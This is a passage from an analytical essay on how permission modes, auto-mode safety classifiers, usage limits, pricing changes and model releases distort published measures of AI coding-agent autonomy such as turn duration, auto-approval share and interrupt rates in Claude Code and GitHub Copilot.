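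Those people also choose the mode to suit the task. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck about an agent he ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., but he goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews colleagues' code for him. Chad Kunsman, at the payroll company Gusto, works in bursts of about twenty minutes and leaves auto mode when a session touches production systems. Part of the ninefold difference probably reflects the kind of work people do in each mode. For someone who only assigns ten-minute jobs and used to get a prompt every four minutes, the time between prompts can rise to ten minutes at most, a factor of 2.5.

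Even if the factor were nine for everyone who switched, the time between pauses across the whole product would rise by much less. For example, Claude might pause every 4 minutes in Manual mode (15 times an hour) and every 36 minutes in auto mode (about 1.7 times an hour). If auto mode accounts for 60% of working hours and Manual for the rest, the average is 0.6 × 1.7 + 0.4 × 15 = 7 pauses an hour, 6 of them in Manual mode. That is one pause every 8.6 minutes, about 2.1 times the original 4 minutes.

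"Interruptions" in this comparison also seems to mean pauses by Claude, since Vorwerck attributes the gain to sessions pausing less often. The interrupt rate instead measures how often users stop the agent, which they may do more often when they approve fewer actions in advance. The same switch could therefore both lengthen the time between pauses and raise the interrupt rate.

### Whether a classifier's approval counts

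Before auto mode existed, an analyst could treat "no human approved this" and "nothing checked this" as roughly the same. In auto mode, an action can be checked without a human approving it. In an invented example, 25% of sessions run in bypass mode and 75% in Manual mode before the default changes. Afterwards, 60% run in auto mode, 15% in bypass mode and 25% in Manual mode.

| Definition of "auto-approved" | Before | After |
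|---|---|---|
| No human approves each action (auto and bypass) | 25% | 75% |
| No human or classifier approves (bypass only) | 25% | 15% |

On the same sessions, one definition gives a rise of 50 points and the other a fall of 10. If no sessions switched between Manual and bypass mode, 50 points of sessions moved to a classifier from human approval and 10 points from no check at all. The upper row shows how much people still supervise the agent and matches the usual meaning of the auto-approve share. A security team that wants to know how much runs unchecked needs the lower row. Publishing the three modes separately would let readers calculate either series.

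The lower row is still only approximate. Anthropic said at launch that the classifier did not review actions such as reading files or editing files inside the project, which went ahead automatically. It reviewed shell commands, web requests and other actions with more potential for harm. On 23 September, Anthropic extended the review to read-only shell commands where the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers. The measured share of actions that a classifier checks would have jumped that day, even though users had done nothing different.

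Auto mode sessions can still involve human approval. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually tries another approach, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At Gusto, roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included at least one denial. Most of these sessions probably never reached the limit, but an analyst has to decide how to count a session that starts in auto mode and ends with a person approving commands.

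Customers who build such series from their own logs may not be able to recalculate earlier figures. On 15 October, two months after the August switch, Anthropic added the permission mode and the classifier's verdict to the log entry for each tool decision, so that users could tell the classifier's decisions from those made by permission rules. Logs from before that date may show that an action went ahead without a prompt but not whether a classifier reviewed it.

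Renaming a mode could cause a similar problem. On 3 July, Anthropic renamed the "default" permission mode "Manual" but continued to accept the old name in settings. An analyst who searches only for "default" could miss sessions recorded under the new name and conclude that manual approval was falling sharply, even though the default itself did not change until six weeks later.

### Features that change where a turn begins or ends

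Permission prompts also affect turn duration, so making auto mode the default can lower or raise the average, depending on how the log treats waiting time. For example, a job might need 12 minutes of agent work and have three evenly spaced prompts, each of which the user takes two minutes to answer. If the log counts the waiting time as part of the turn, the job is one turn of 18 minutes, and auto mode cuts the average by a third, to 12 minutes. If each prompt ends the turn, the job is four turns of 3 minutes, and auto mode quadruples the average to 12 minutes.

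In plan mode, Claude studies the task and writes a plan, which the user accepts or rejects before the work starts. If the approval dialog ends the turn, planning and building count as separate turns, so more use of plan mode lowers average turn duration and raises the number of turns per session. At the 39% rejection rate, each accepted plan takes about 1.6 attempts on average if Claude writes a new plan after every rejection.

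Anthropic changed this dialog several times in 2026. On 9 January, it added a keyboard shortcut for the option to auto-accept edits, which probably reduced approvals during the building stage. On 20 March, it hid the option to clear the conversation when accepting a plan. If clearing starts a new session in the log, this change would produce fewer, longer sessions. From 22 July, when plan mode was combined with auto mode, Claude Code stopped asking the user about shell commands it couldn't prove were read-only and let the classifier decide. Planning turns should have become longer, with fewer human approvals.

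**Clarifying questions.** Claude can pause to ask the user a multiple-choice question. On 28 May, Anthropic restricted these questions to decisions that Claude can't make itself. Fewer questions should mean longer turns and a lower rate of Claude-initiated stops. But the model Opus 4.8 became available in Claude Code on the same day, so we can't tell from the date alone which of the two caused a shift in these measures.

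Until 3 July, a question could time out, and Claude would continue without an answer. Since then, it waits by default. If a question ends the turn, this change shortens unattended runs, because Claude no longer works past the question. If the wait counts toward the turn's length, the change makes turns longer, possibly by a lot. A question asked at 6 p.m. and answered at 9 a.m. the next day adds 15 hours to the turn. If this happened in only two in every 1,000 turns, those waits would determine the 99.9th percentile.

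Users can queue messages while Claude is working. On 17 September, Anthropic added a key that interrupted the turn and sent all queued messages at once. If logs counted this as an interruption, the recorded interrupt rate would rise and turns would become shorter. On 23 September, Anthropic changed the key to move running tools to the background instead of cancelling the turn, which should have brought both measures back towards their old levels. People who updated promptly would have had the interrupting version for six days, long enough to cause a bump in weekly data.

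A change on 1 October probably lengthened turns slightly. Replies that users send from the agent view, a screen that lists all their sessions, began to arrive as queued messages. Most commands sent from there during a turn now wait until the turn ends.

Running subagents in the background can shorten recorded turns even when the agents do as much work as before without a human. Suppose the main agent works for 10 minutes and then needs a subagent's result, which takes another 20. If the main agent waits, its turn is logged as 30 minutes. If the subagent runs in the background, the main agent can end its turn after 10 minutes and start another short one when the result arrives, so the recorded turn duration falls by more than half.

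On 1 July, after a gradual rollout, Anthropic made subagents run in the background by default. It applied this default more strictly in the desktop app and VS Code on 16 October. Both changes should shorten the main agent's turns. A change on 25 June should lengthen them, because Claude Code stopped telling the main agent to end its response after launching a background agent, so it could carry on with other tasks. Since 27 May, the on-screen timer has reported cumulative time once background agents finish. Durations copied from the screen could therefore increase in the same months that the main agent's own turns got shorter.

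Subagents can also lower the interrupt rate even when users stop the agent just as often. One interruption in 200 tool calls is 5 per thousand, but if subagents add 300 calls to the same job, the rate falls to 2 per thousand. Anthropic began letting subagents start their own subagents on 10 June, turned this off by default on 21 July and restored it in a more limited form on 24 July, so the number of calls per job may have fallen and risen again within a week. Before 22 June, Claude Code automatically refused permission requests from background subagents. It then began showing them to the user, which adds pauses and human decisions to jobs that previously had neither.

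**Background sessions.** Users can also leave whole sessions running unattended. From 1 July, agents launched from the agent view could finish a coding task by saving the changes and opening a draft proposal to merge them, instead of stopping to ask. This should make turns longer and questions rarer. On 17 July, Anthropic changed the "/fork" command to copy the conversation into a new background session instead of starting a subagent within the existing one. The same work now counts as two sessions, which raises the session total and gives that user more weight in any average across sessions.

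Background agents also affect how interruptions are counted. Since 18 February, pressing escape in the terminal to cancel the main agent has left background agents running. Anthropic made the same change on 30 September in VS Code, where users can stop the remaining agents one by one. Someone who wants to halt a main agent and three background agents may now need four actions instead of one. Counting all four quadruples the interrupt rate for the same decision. The rate stays the same if only the first is counted, but the background agents may keep working long after the recorded end of the turn.

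## Usage limits and prices

A turn can also end because the user has run out of allowance. Most paid Claude plans have a weekly limit and a five-hour limit, which restrains short bursts of heavy use. Until September 2026, Claude Code stopped as soon as a subscriber reached the five-hour limit, even in the middle of an edit. The turn would then appear short in the log, although neither the user nor the agent had decided to stop.

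Usage limits and prices can change an autonomy trend by cutting long runs short, by making people ration agent work or choose cheaper models, and by changing who keeps using the product. None of these is a measurement break, but anyone who treats turn duration as a sign of trust could easily mistake a tighter usage limit for declining trust in the agent.

### How a limit shortens the longest runs

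Suppose a product logs 10,000 turns a week, and a new rule stops every turn at 45 minutes.

| Length without the cap | Number of turns | Length with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9,000 | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 850 | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 110 | 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 25 | 45 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 15 | 45 minutes |

The 99.9th percentile falls from 120 minutes to 45 because it depends on the ten longest turns. The median stays at 1 minute and the 99th percentile at 30, while the mean falls from 2.4 minutes to 2.3. If users restart the interrupted jobs immediately, a two-hour run becomes turns of 45, 45 and 30 minutes. The agent then does as much work as before, but the 99.9th percentile is still 45 minutes.

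Real limits are based on usage rather than minutes, so a run that starts when little of the user's allowance is left may stop early while a longer run finishes. If a limit stops ten of the two-hour runs after 40 minutes and affects no other runs, the 99.9th percentile falls to 60 minutes. If users later resume those ten runs and the log records the remaining 80 minutes of each as a new turn, it falls only to 80 minutes.

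Statisticians call a run that stops at a usage limit censored, because the log shows only a minimum for how long it would have lasted. Standard methods for censored data, such as the Kaplan–Meier estimator, assume that interrupted runs would have continued about as long as others that had reached the same length. That is doubtful here, since the runs that use up an allowance fastest may also be the most ambitious. It is simpler to publish the share of turns that end at a limit, and it also helps to exclude these stops from the interrupt rate, which would otherwise rise even if users interrupted no more often.

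For subscribers who switch on usage credits, reaching a usage limit works more like a price increase than a cutoff. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains that their requests continue at API prices until they reach a spending limit or their balance runs out.

### Rationing and departures

Jeroen Vonk, a Claude Code user, schedules heavy work, such as a two-hour agent run on a code base, for just after his weekly usage limit resets. Vonk (2026) writes in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* that he built this routine while the limits were temporarily higher. His long runs would therefore follow a weekly cycle. Across all subscribers, these cycles should mostly cancel out because, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, each account has its own reset time.

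Usage limits can raise or lower a measure of autonomy. Suppose a user wants three long runs a week, which use 20 units each, and 60 short turns, which use 1 unit each. Together they need 120 units, and long runs make up 4.8% of the turns. If the weekly allowance is 100 units, the user can give up one long run, which lowers the long-run share to 3.2%, or 20 short turns, which raises it to 7%.

Others will make their allowance last longer by switching models. Anthropic advises people who want to control credit spending to use its cheaper Haiku and Sonnet models for most tasks, and to plan intensive work around the five-hour windows. Max and Ultra subscribers have a separate weekly limit for Fable, Anthropic's more expensive model family. A subscriber who reaches that limit on Wednesday may use another model for the rest of the week, and the turns can get longer or shorter depending on that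 model's speed and skill.

Users who leave can lower the 99.9th percentile as much as a limit that interrupts runs. In the invented product, suppose the people behind ten of the fifteen two-hour runs cancel their subscriptions. The ten longest remaining turns are five of two hours and five of one hour, so the 99.9th percentile is 60 minutes, the same as when a limit stopped ten runs early. An analyst can separate these cases by following only accounts that were active both before and after the change.

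### Claude Code's limits since August 2025

In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits that it estimated would apply to less than 5% of subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some people were running Claude Code around the clock, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. The customer notice *New Weekly Usage Limits for Claude Code Subscription Users* gives the start date as 28 August and also mentions account sharing and the resale of access.

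| Date | Change for subscribers |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | Weekly limits begin, on top of the five-hour limits |
| 25–31 December 2025 | Both limits double on Pro and Max |
| 13–28 March 2026 | Limits double at off-peak hours |
| 23–26 March 2026 | Five-hour allowances start to run out faster at peak hours |
| 6 May 2026 | Five-hour limits double; the peak-hour reduction ends on Pro and Max |
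| 13 May 2026 | Weekly limits rise 50% for a limited time |
| 14 September 2026 | A permanent 25% rise replaces the temporary 50% |
| Late September 2026 | Claude Code works on to a natural stopping point after reaching the five-hour limit |
| 30 October 2026 | News of the end of the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts |

The December and March entries come from pforret's *Timeline of Claude Session Limits*, a secondary record that cites Anthropic's help pages and press reports. Anthropic's headline series on turn duration rose from late September 2025 to early January 2026. In September and October, users of the new Sonnet 4.5 model complained that their allowances ran out far sooner than before, and at the end of December Anthropic doubled the limits. Unusually tight limits at the start of the series and loose ones near the end would both exaggerate the rise.

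The effect is probably small, though. The complaints come from people who had a reason to complain, and the climb was smooth over three months, while the holiday offer lasted one week. The end of the offer doesn't explain the later decline well either, because the decline began in mid-January and a seven-day average would have stopped including days from the offer by 7 January.

In March, the off-peak promotion and the peak-hour cuts overlapped. Both gave people a reason to move work out of the peak, which ran from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Those hours fall in the afternoon in Europe, so a programmer there might have started big jobs in the evening and let them run unattended, which would lengthen turns and reduce interruptions. Anthropic estimated that the peak-hour cuts affected about 7% of users.

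The May changes came with a deal for computing capacity from SpaceX. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* sets out the new five-hour limits, and Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) dates them to 6 May. The weekly limits did not rise until 13 May. If a weekly allowance covered ten full five-hour windows before 6 May, it covered only five of the larger windows afterwards, and 7.5 once the weekly limit rose. Individual runs could therefore get longer from 6 May, while the heaviest users ran out of their weekly allowance sooner. Because the two changes were only seven days apart, their effects are hard to separate in weekly data.

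Anthropic repeatedly extended the 50% increase in Claude Code's weekly limits. The first end date was 13 July, according to VibecodedThis' *Claude Code Weekly Limits Are Up 50%, Backed by SpaceX Compute* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* gives 19 July, and later versions of the page give 19 August and then 31 August. By these dates, the move to 31 August was the third extension, though Vonk counts it as the fourth. On 29 August, Anthropic extended the increase again, to 14 September, and announced what would follow.

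Reece (2026) reproduces that announcement in full. Anthropic was "permanently raising standard weekly limits in Claude Code by 25%", which "works out to a 17% reduction" compared with the limits in force that day. Both figures are right because a promotion had already raised the limits by 50%. If the old standard limit is 100, the promotional limit was 150 and the permanent limit is 125, which is 25% above the old standard but 16.7% below the promotional limit. Le Monde Informatique's *Claude Code : ses limites hebdomadaires actuelles réduites de 17 %* and Notebookcheck's *Anthropic announces a 25% increase to Claude Code limits* both explain the cut, whereas Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, leads with the increase.

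Someone who labels 14 September "limits raised" on a chart would expect longer runs but probably see shorter ones. paddo (2026), in *The Raise That Is a Cut*, argues that a four-month promotion had in effect become the product, and Vonk's routine fits that view. The change to use in a comparison depends on the baseline, and is either a 25% rise from the previous September or a 16.7% cut from August. In a regression, it is safest to enter the limit itself (100, then 150, then 125) instead of a yes-or-no variable for a change.

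Two later changes affect the longest runs most directly. GameBusiness.jp's *Claude Codeがもうひと踏ん張りする新機能、5時間制限に達してもキリの良いところまで継続* (28 September 2026) reports that when Claude Code reaches the five-hour limit, it now draws a small, fixed amount from the weekly allowance to continue to a sensible stopping point. According to the report, this happens once a week on Pro but every time on Max and Team Premium. Interrupted runs should have become slightly longer, particularly on the more expensive plans. Auto mode became the default on every plan in the terminal and VS Code on the day of that report, so a rise in turn duration around then has at least two possible causes.

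A month later, EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that the $200 Max plan was becoming Ultra and that most of its existing subscribers would no longer have a five-hour limit. Their weekly allowance stayed the same. This small group probably accounts for many of the longest runs, so the 99.9th percentile could jump even if total agent use didn't grow.

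### Copilot's move from requests to tokens

GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant with an agent mode, changed its billing twice, a year apart. On 18 June 2025, GitHub began to enforce monthly allowances of premium requests, the units that users spend on additional models and features. It reset every counter to zero that day, and allowances renew on the first of each month. Users therefore had a full month's allowance for the last 13 days of June. Many would not have been affected by the limit until July, so a search for a break in the week of 18 June could easily find nothing.

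Users who ran out of their allowance could also keep using the agent, because paid plans included unlimited use of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in agent mode. The allowance would probably have affected people's choice of model more than how much they used the agent.

On 1 June 2026, GitHub replaced premium requests with AI Credits, which users spend according to the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Users could also no longer continue on a cheaper model after their allowance ran out. GitHub's reason was that a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the user the same amount.

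The old per-request pricing favored long runs. An hour-long job used one request if the user gave it as a single instruction, but six if the user split it into six steps and checked the work after each. Under token pricing, both approaches cost roughly the same if the agent does the same work. The switch removes a reason to leave the agent alone, so turns might get shorter and human checks more common, even among people who trust the agent as much as before. People may also delegate less because long sessions now cost more.

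The change also took effect in stages. Business customers on the $19 plan received $30 of credits a month from June to August, and Enterprise customers on the $39 plan received $70. In September, the included credits fell by 37% for Business and 44% for Enterprise, so for many companies limits were tighter in September than in June. Individual subscribers with annual plans kept request-based billing, which makes them a possible comparison group.

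The mix of users changed too. When the new billing began, GitHub was still not accepting new individual subscribers. With few newcomers, the average user becomes more experienced every week. If experienced Copilot users auto-approve more often than newcomers, as Claude Code users do, the overall auto-approval rate would rise even if nobody changed their habits.

The public evidence on Copilot and Claude Code consists of allowances, prices, complaints and company estimates of how many people a limit would affect. None of it measures what happened to turn duration, auto-approval or interruptions. It is easy to explain how limits and prices could affect these measures, but the size of their effects on real autonomy trends is unknown.

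### Promotions that look like growth

A promotion should temporarily raise the number of long runs. Several promotions can look like a trend if each lasts longer than the one before. Suppose the 99.9th percentile of run length is 40 minutes on ordinary days and 50 minutes on promotion days, and an analyst averages the daily values by quarter. The table applies these numbers to the dates of Claude Code's three temporary limit increases and leaves out permanent changes.

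| Quarter | Days with a promotion | Average of daily values |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 7 of 92 | 40.8 minutes |
| January–March 2026 | 16 of 90 | 41.8 minutes |
| April–June 2026 | 49 of 91 | 45.4 minutes |
| July–September 2026 | 75 of 92 | 48.2 minutes |

The average rises every quarter, although an ordinary day is the same at the end as at the beginning. A daily chart would show the separate steps. Leaving out the promotional days also works in this example, but not in the real data, because every day since 13 May has had either the temporary or the permanent increase in weekly limits.

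When a temporary increase in usage limits is about to end, people may bring big jobs forward, which produces a peak before the deadline and a dip after it. Anthropic's repeated extensions of the 50% increase could have caused several such rushes, even though the limits weren't cut after each one.

Limit resets give people extra usage without changing the limit. When Anthropic resets everyone at once, as on 23 April 2026, any temporary rise in use should start on a known date. But when it released the model Opus 5.5 in late September, Anthropic gave each user a reset they could use at any time until 23 October. GameBusiness.jp points out that the regular weekly reset still happens on schedule, so a user who uses the extra one on Friday afternoon gains little if the regular one is due that evening. The extra work from these optional resets would be spread unevenly over a month.

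The resets that came with Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November could last much longer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote*, the German version of its help page, says they restore whatever part of the weekly allowance the user has spent on Fable models. Someone who has used 50% of the allowance on Fable and 30% on other models goes from 80% used back to 30%. Fable can take up at most half the weekly limit, so one reset restores at most half, as Digital Matters' *Claude Fable Limit Reset* (2026) notes.

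Pro subscribers got one reset and a week of Fable access, which both expired on 16 November, so any effect on their series should be short and sharp. Max and Ultra subscribers have until 8 March 2027, so their extra runs may be spread thinly over four months, perhaps with an increase near the deadline.

The number of resets on those plans also depends on how long someone has subscribed: one for less than six months, two for six to twelve months and three for longer. If people use the resets for long agent runs, the gap in run length between newer and longer-term subscribers will widen for a while, which could make experience seem to matter more than before. Fable 5.2 came out on the same day as the resets, so longer runs that week could come from the new model, the extra allowance or both.

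## Model version swaps

A new model can change an autonomy series even when the same people keep using the same interface. In April 2026, Anthropic made Opus 4.7 the default model in Claude Code for Max subscribers. After the switch, the agent may have handled the same request at a different pace, taken different steps and stopped to ask at different points, which would be a behaviour break. But a change at a model release is hard to interpret until we know what about the model caused it, because a model that simply writes faster shortens turns without making the agent less independent.

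### How a new model affects duration, actions and interruptions

The directions below are mostly deductions from how the measures work, with everything else held equal.

| With the new model | Turn duration | Actions per prompt | Interrupts per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is faster | Shorter | Same | Fewer |
| Tasks need fewer steps | Shorter | Fewer | Fewer |
| The agent asks fewer questions | Longer | More | More |
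| The agent reasons more before acting | Longer | Unclear | Unclear |
| Users assign harder tasks | Longer | More | More |

**Steps.** A model that finds the faulty file at once saves the tool calls that an older model spent searching. The two versions of the interrupt rate can then move in opposite directions. Suppose users interrupt 30 of every 100 jobs, and each job takes 60 tool calls. That is 5 interruptions per thousand calls. If the new model needs only 40 calls per job and users interrupt 26 jobs, the rate per job falls but the rate per thousand calls rises to 6.5. (A better model may also keep going where the old one gave up, which adds steps.)

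A new model may stop less often to ask the user questions. In Anthropic's February study, 35% of the stops that Claude initiated were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 12% were to ask for missing credentials or access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that testers found the model could handle ambiguity "without hand-holding". A model that halved the stops for choices and vague requests would initiate about 24% fewer stops overall, though it would still have to stop for missing credentials or access. Actions per prompt should rise as a result. In its later study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found about 16 actions per prompt where Claude made most of the planning decisions, and about eight where the user kept control of execution.

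Users can set how much a model reasons before it acts, and since Opus 4.6, adaptive thinking has let the model vary this itself. On a benchmark cited in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Claude Code running the same model, Opus 4.8, took 8.8 minutes per task at medium effort and about twice as long, 17.7 minutes, at maximum effort. Extra reasoning might reduce the number of actions by preventing failed attempts, or increase it by leading to more checking.

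People give a better model harder work, but not straight away. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a study of developers at 500 companies that use Cursor, a coding tool. The study ran from July 2025 to March 2026, during which two major models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, came out. Developers first did more work of similar complexity, then moved on to more complex tasks after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, high-complexity messages grew by 68% and low-complexity ones by 22%.

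The study doesn't measure turn duration, and the timing of the growth it reports in complex messages is a little puzzling. Most of that growth came in the last six weeks, which probably fall around or after the release of Opus 4.6, so some of it may be a response to that model. But a lag is plausible, because people need time to find out what a new model can do. With such a lag, comparing the week before a release with the week after captures the changes in speed, steps and questions but misses most of the change in tasks. A series could easily dip at a release and then rise above its old level two months later.

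Harder tasks also affect duration less than they otherwise would, because users interrupt more often as tasks get more complex, and Claude's own stops increase even faster.

### Speed with the work held constant

Claude Code's fast mode isolates the effect of speed, because it runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster and, according to Anthropic, with the same quality. Take a 45-minute turn in which the agent spends 30 minutes generating text and 15 minutes running tests. Fast mode cuts the 30 minutes to 12 and leaves the tests alone, so the turn lasts 27 minutes. The work is identical, but the measured duration falls by 40%. In general:

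new duration = generation time / speed-up + all other time

If the turn had instead been 15 minutes of generation and 30 minutes of tests, it would fall only to 36 minutes. Waiting can take up most of the time in the longest runs. Jellyfish Research found an agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and a faster model would barely shorten that run. The 27-minute figure is also a best case, because Anthropic's *Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8 waitlist* applies the factor of 2.5 to output speed, and the time a model takes to read its input may not shrink as much.

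In this example, the interrupt rate may change even though actions per prompt stay the same. Anthropic found that 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive". If a faster model removed all of these, an interrupt rate of 9% of turns would fall to about 7.5%, with no change in how closely people supervise.

Fast mode probably has little effect on the published 99.9th percentile. It launched on 7 February 2026 at three times the normal price, due to rise to six times after 16 February (Willison, 2026). Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks, and users who reach the fast-mode rate limit drop back to standard speed, so one long turn can include both. Fast mode can't have started the decline in turn duration, which began about three weeks before the launch. A faster new default model would affect far more turns.

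### Did turn duration rise too smoothly for models to be the cause?

The rise from 25 to 45 minutes was smooth. Anthropic argues that the curve would jump at each model launch if autonomy depended purely on model capability, and takes the absence of jumps as a sign that existing models could handle more independence than people give them.

According to Longterm Wiki's *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, Haiku 4.5 on 15 October and Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Opus 4.6 followed on 5 February 2026, after the rise had ended. Three releases is a small sample, and only Opus 4.5 tests the argument well. Sonnet 4.5 came out just as the rise began, so there is very little earlier data to compare it with. Haiku is Anthropic's small, fast model, which few people would choose for a 45-minute run.

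Programmers did experience the remaining release, Opus 4.5, as a jump. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, calls the combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code a key moment for AI-assisted programming. If capability alone set the length of the longest turns, the curve should jump in late November.

The seven-day average alone could not have hidden a large jump. The average normally rose by about 0.2 minutes a day. If Opus 4.5 had added ten minutes overnight, the average would have risen by about 1.6 minutes a day for a week, eight times the usual rate, and then returned to that rate.

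Gradual migration could have hidden a larger increase. If the users with the longest turns had moved to Opus 4.5 evenly over six weeks, the same ten-minute increase would have added roughly 1.7 minutes a week to a curve already rising by 1.4 minutes a week. On a chart covering several months, that would look like a bend rather than a jump. However, these users are probably among the first to try a new model, so six weeks may be too long.

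Extreme percentiles are also noisy because they depend on few turns. If turns over twice a given length are a quarter as common, the standard error of the 99.9th percentile is roughly 1/(2√k) of its value, where k is the number of turns above it. A company that logs 10,000 turns a week has ten such turns, so the error is about 16%, or more than five minutes on a 35-minute figure. With a million turns, the error is about half a minute. Anthropic's curve covers all interactive Claude Code use, so random noise is unlikely to have hidden a ten-minute jump there. However, if a few people produce many of the long turns, the series is noisier than this formula implies.

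The possibility that other changes offset the jump is harder to dismiss. HackerNoon's *Claude Opus 4.5 Targets Long, Tool-Heavy Tasks in Real Codebases* reports that, alongside the model's release, Claude began to ask clarifying questions at the start of plan mode, which should shorten turns, and Anthropic removed Opus-specific usage caps, which should lengthen them. If the model and the removal of caps added eight minutes to the longest turns and the questions cut six, the chart would show a rise of two minutes. Something similar could have happened in October. The changelog copied by Claude Fast shows that on 16 October Claude Code began to move long-running commands to the background instead of killing them, and that two days later Claude began to ask more questions in plan mode.

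The argument's biggest weakness is probably that people take time to assign harder tasks to a new model. If the delay is four to six weeks, the effect of Opus 4.5 would appear between 22 December and 5 January, during the last part of the rise in turn duration and in the same fortnight as Anthropic's holiday doubling of usage limits. The effect of Sonnet 4.5 would appear in late October and early November. If different people discover a model's abilities at different times, two sudden improvements in capability could produce one fairly smooth rise.

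The curve rules out the simplest explanation, that a new model immediately and substantially lengthens the longest turns and nothing offsets it. The rise also continued between 15 October and 24 November, when Anthropic released no new model. If the rise was linear, those weeks account for about eight minutes of the 20-minute increase, which the immediate effects of new releases can't explain. Anthropic's claim that the increase isn't "purely" a result of capability is therefore reasonable. But the curve can't distinguish growing trust in existing models from a delayed response to better ones.

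Events after the window make the pattern look less smooth. According to Latent Space, the same chart shows a rebound with the release of Opus 4.6, after the dip in January and early February. The study appeared less than two weeks after that release, too soon to tell a lasting jump from a brief burst of experimentation.

### Turn duration before and after Opus 4.7

Jellyfish Research measured the 99.9th percentile of turn duration for each model in its customers' use of Claude Code in spring 2026. For Opus 4.6, it stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes over two months. For Opus 4.7, it started lower, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. Jellyfish concludes that new models like Opus 4.7 are enabling agents to run longer. But 90 minutes is well within the range for Opus 4.6, so the data show a temporary peak more clearly than a lasting rise.

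Jellyfish's chart shows Opus 4.7 starting in mid-March, but Anthropic's changelog dates its arrival in Claude Code to 16 April. Unless some customers had early access, either the dates or the model labels are wrong. If the series began in mid-April, the "stable" period lasted two weeks at most.

The peak may also have causes other than the model. In the first days after a release, the new model's percentile is calculated from very few turns, many of them by enthusiasts testing its limits. Anthropic (2026) also introduced an effort level, "xhigh", between high and maximum, and applied it by default the first time a user switched to Opus 4.7. On the Max plan, auto mode was at first available only with that model, so switching could also remove permission prompts, though this probably affected few of Jellyfish's corporate customers.

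Splitting the data by model can produce a break even when turn lengths don't change. Suppose an old model handles 400 ambitious jobs a week that take 20 minutes each and 600 routine jobs that take 5, for an average of 11 minutes. Users then move 300 of the ambitious jobs to a new model. Every job takes as long as before, so the average across both models is still 11 minutes. But the old model's average drops to 7.1 minutes and the new model's starts at 20, which looks like a large improvement.

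### Comparisons within one model family

In Anthropic's June 2026 comparison, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork on the autonomy scale. Opus served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When both groups used Sonnet, the gap was 0.26 points. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model.

The remaining 0.11 points may not be an effect of the model, because people choose their model. A programmer may pick Sonnet in Claude Code because the job is simple, for example. The 0.26 is good evidence that Claude's autonomy can differ between products that use the same model family, but it doesn't measure how much autonomy would change if Anthropic replaced one model with another.

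Holding the model family fixed helps even less with a series over time. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 belong to the same family, so a "Sonnet only" trend that runs through February 2026 still contains a model swap. Restricting the series to Sonnet 4.5 removes the swap, but the users who stay with the old version become less typical over time, as in the example of the 1,000 jobs. Following the same users doing the same kinds of tasks on one exact version would show more, because if their turns still got longer, a new model couldn't be the reason.

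In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, a typical prompt set off about five actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert ones, or 2.4 times as many. In a regression that controlled for month, model family, occupation, task value and type of work, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions, or about 1.4 times as many at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Because this difference remains after controlling for model family, an influx of experts after a release could look like an effect of the model.

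### Recording which model did the work

Analysts need the exact model version, effort setting and product version for every session to separate these causes. For example, when Opus 4.8 was released in May, it became the default on Max and several other plans, with effort set to high, according to Anthropic (2026). Opus 4.7's default was xhigh, so users who kept the defaults got a lower effort setting with the newer model, which should shorten turns. According to the release notes reproduced in *Compare Versions*, the same version of Claude Code also gave newer models a shorter set of built-in instructions and introduced the restriction on multiple-choice questions. An analyst whose logs contain only the model's name would attribute the combined effect of these changes to Opus 4.8.

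A model's name may be ambiguous. Claude Code users can select a model by an alias such as "opus", and Anthropic's *Model configuration* warns that these aliases change over time. In autumn 2026, "opus" meant Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own API but Opus 4.6 through Microsoft Foundry. If a company logs only the alias, a model swap looks like an unexplained break, and moving to another cloud provider can reverse the swap. Full names are safer because Anthropic promises that, from the 4.6 generation onwards, a model ID always refers to the same fixed version. For earlier models, a short name without a date pointed to the latest dated version.

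One session can also use several models. The "opusplan" setting uses Opus for planning and Sonnet for the work, so a single label is wrong for part of the session. In early July, Anthropic (2026) switched the built-in Explore subagent from Haiku to the main session's model, capped at Opus, so sessions labelled "Opus" used different models for searching before and after the change. Resumed sessions usually keep their old model, which makes the changeover more gradual.

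Automatic routing, in which the product picks a model for each request, causes a more serious loss of information if the log records only "auto". Suppose jobs average 12 minutes on a strong model and 6 on a cheap one. If the company raises the strong model's share of jobs from 30% to 60%, the overall average rises from 7.8 to 9.6 minutes without a release or any choice by users. An outside analyst would have no release date to check and could not calculate the shares afterwards. Because routers can send harder jobs to the stronger model, even separate averages for each model would partly reflect the routing rule.

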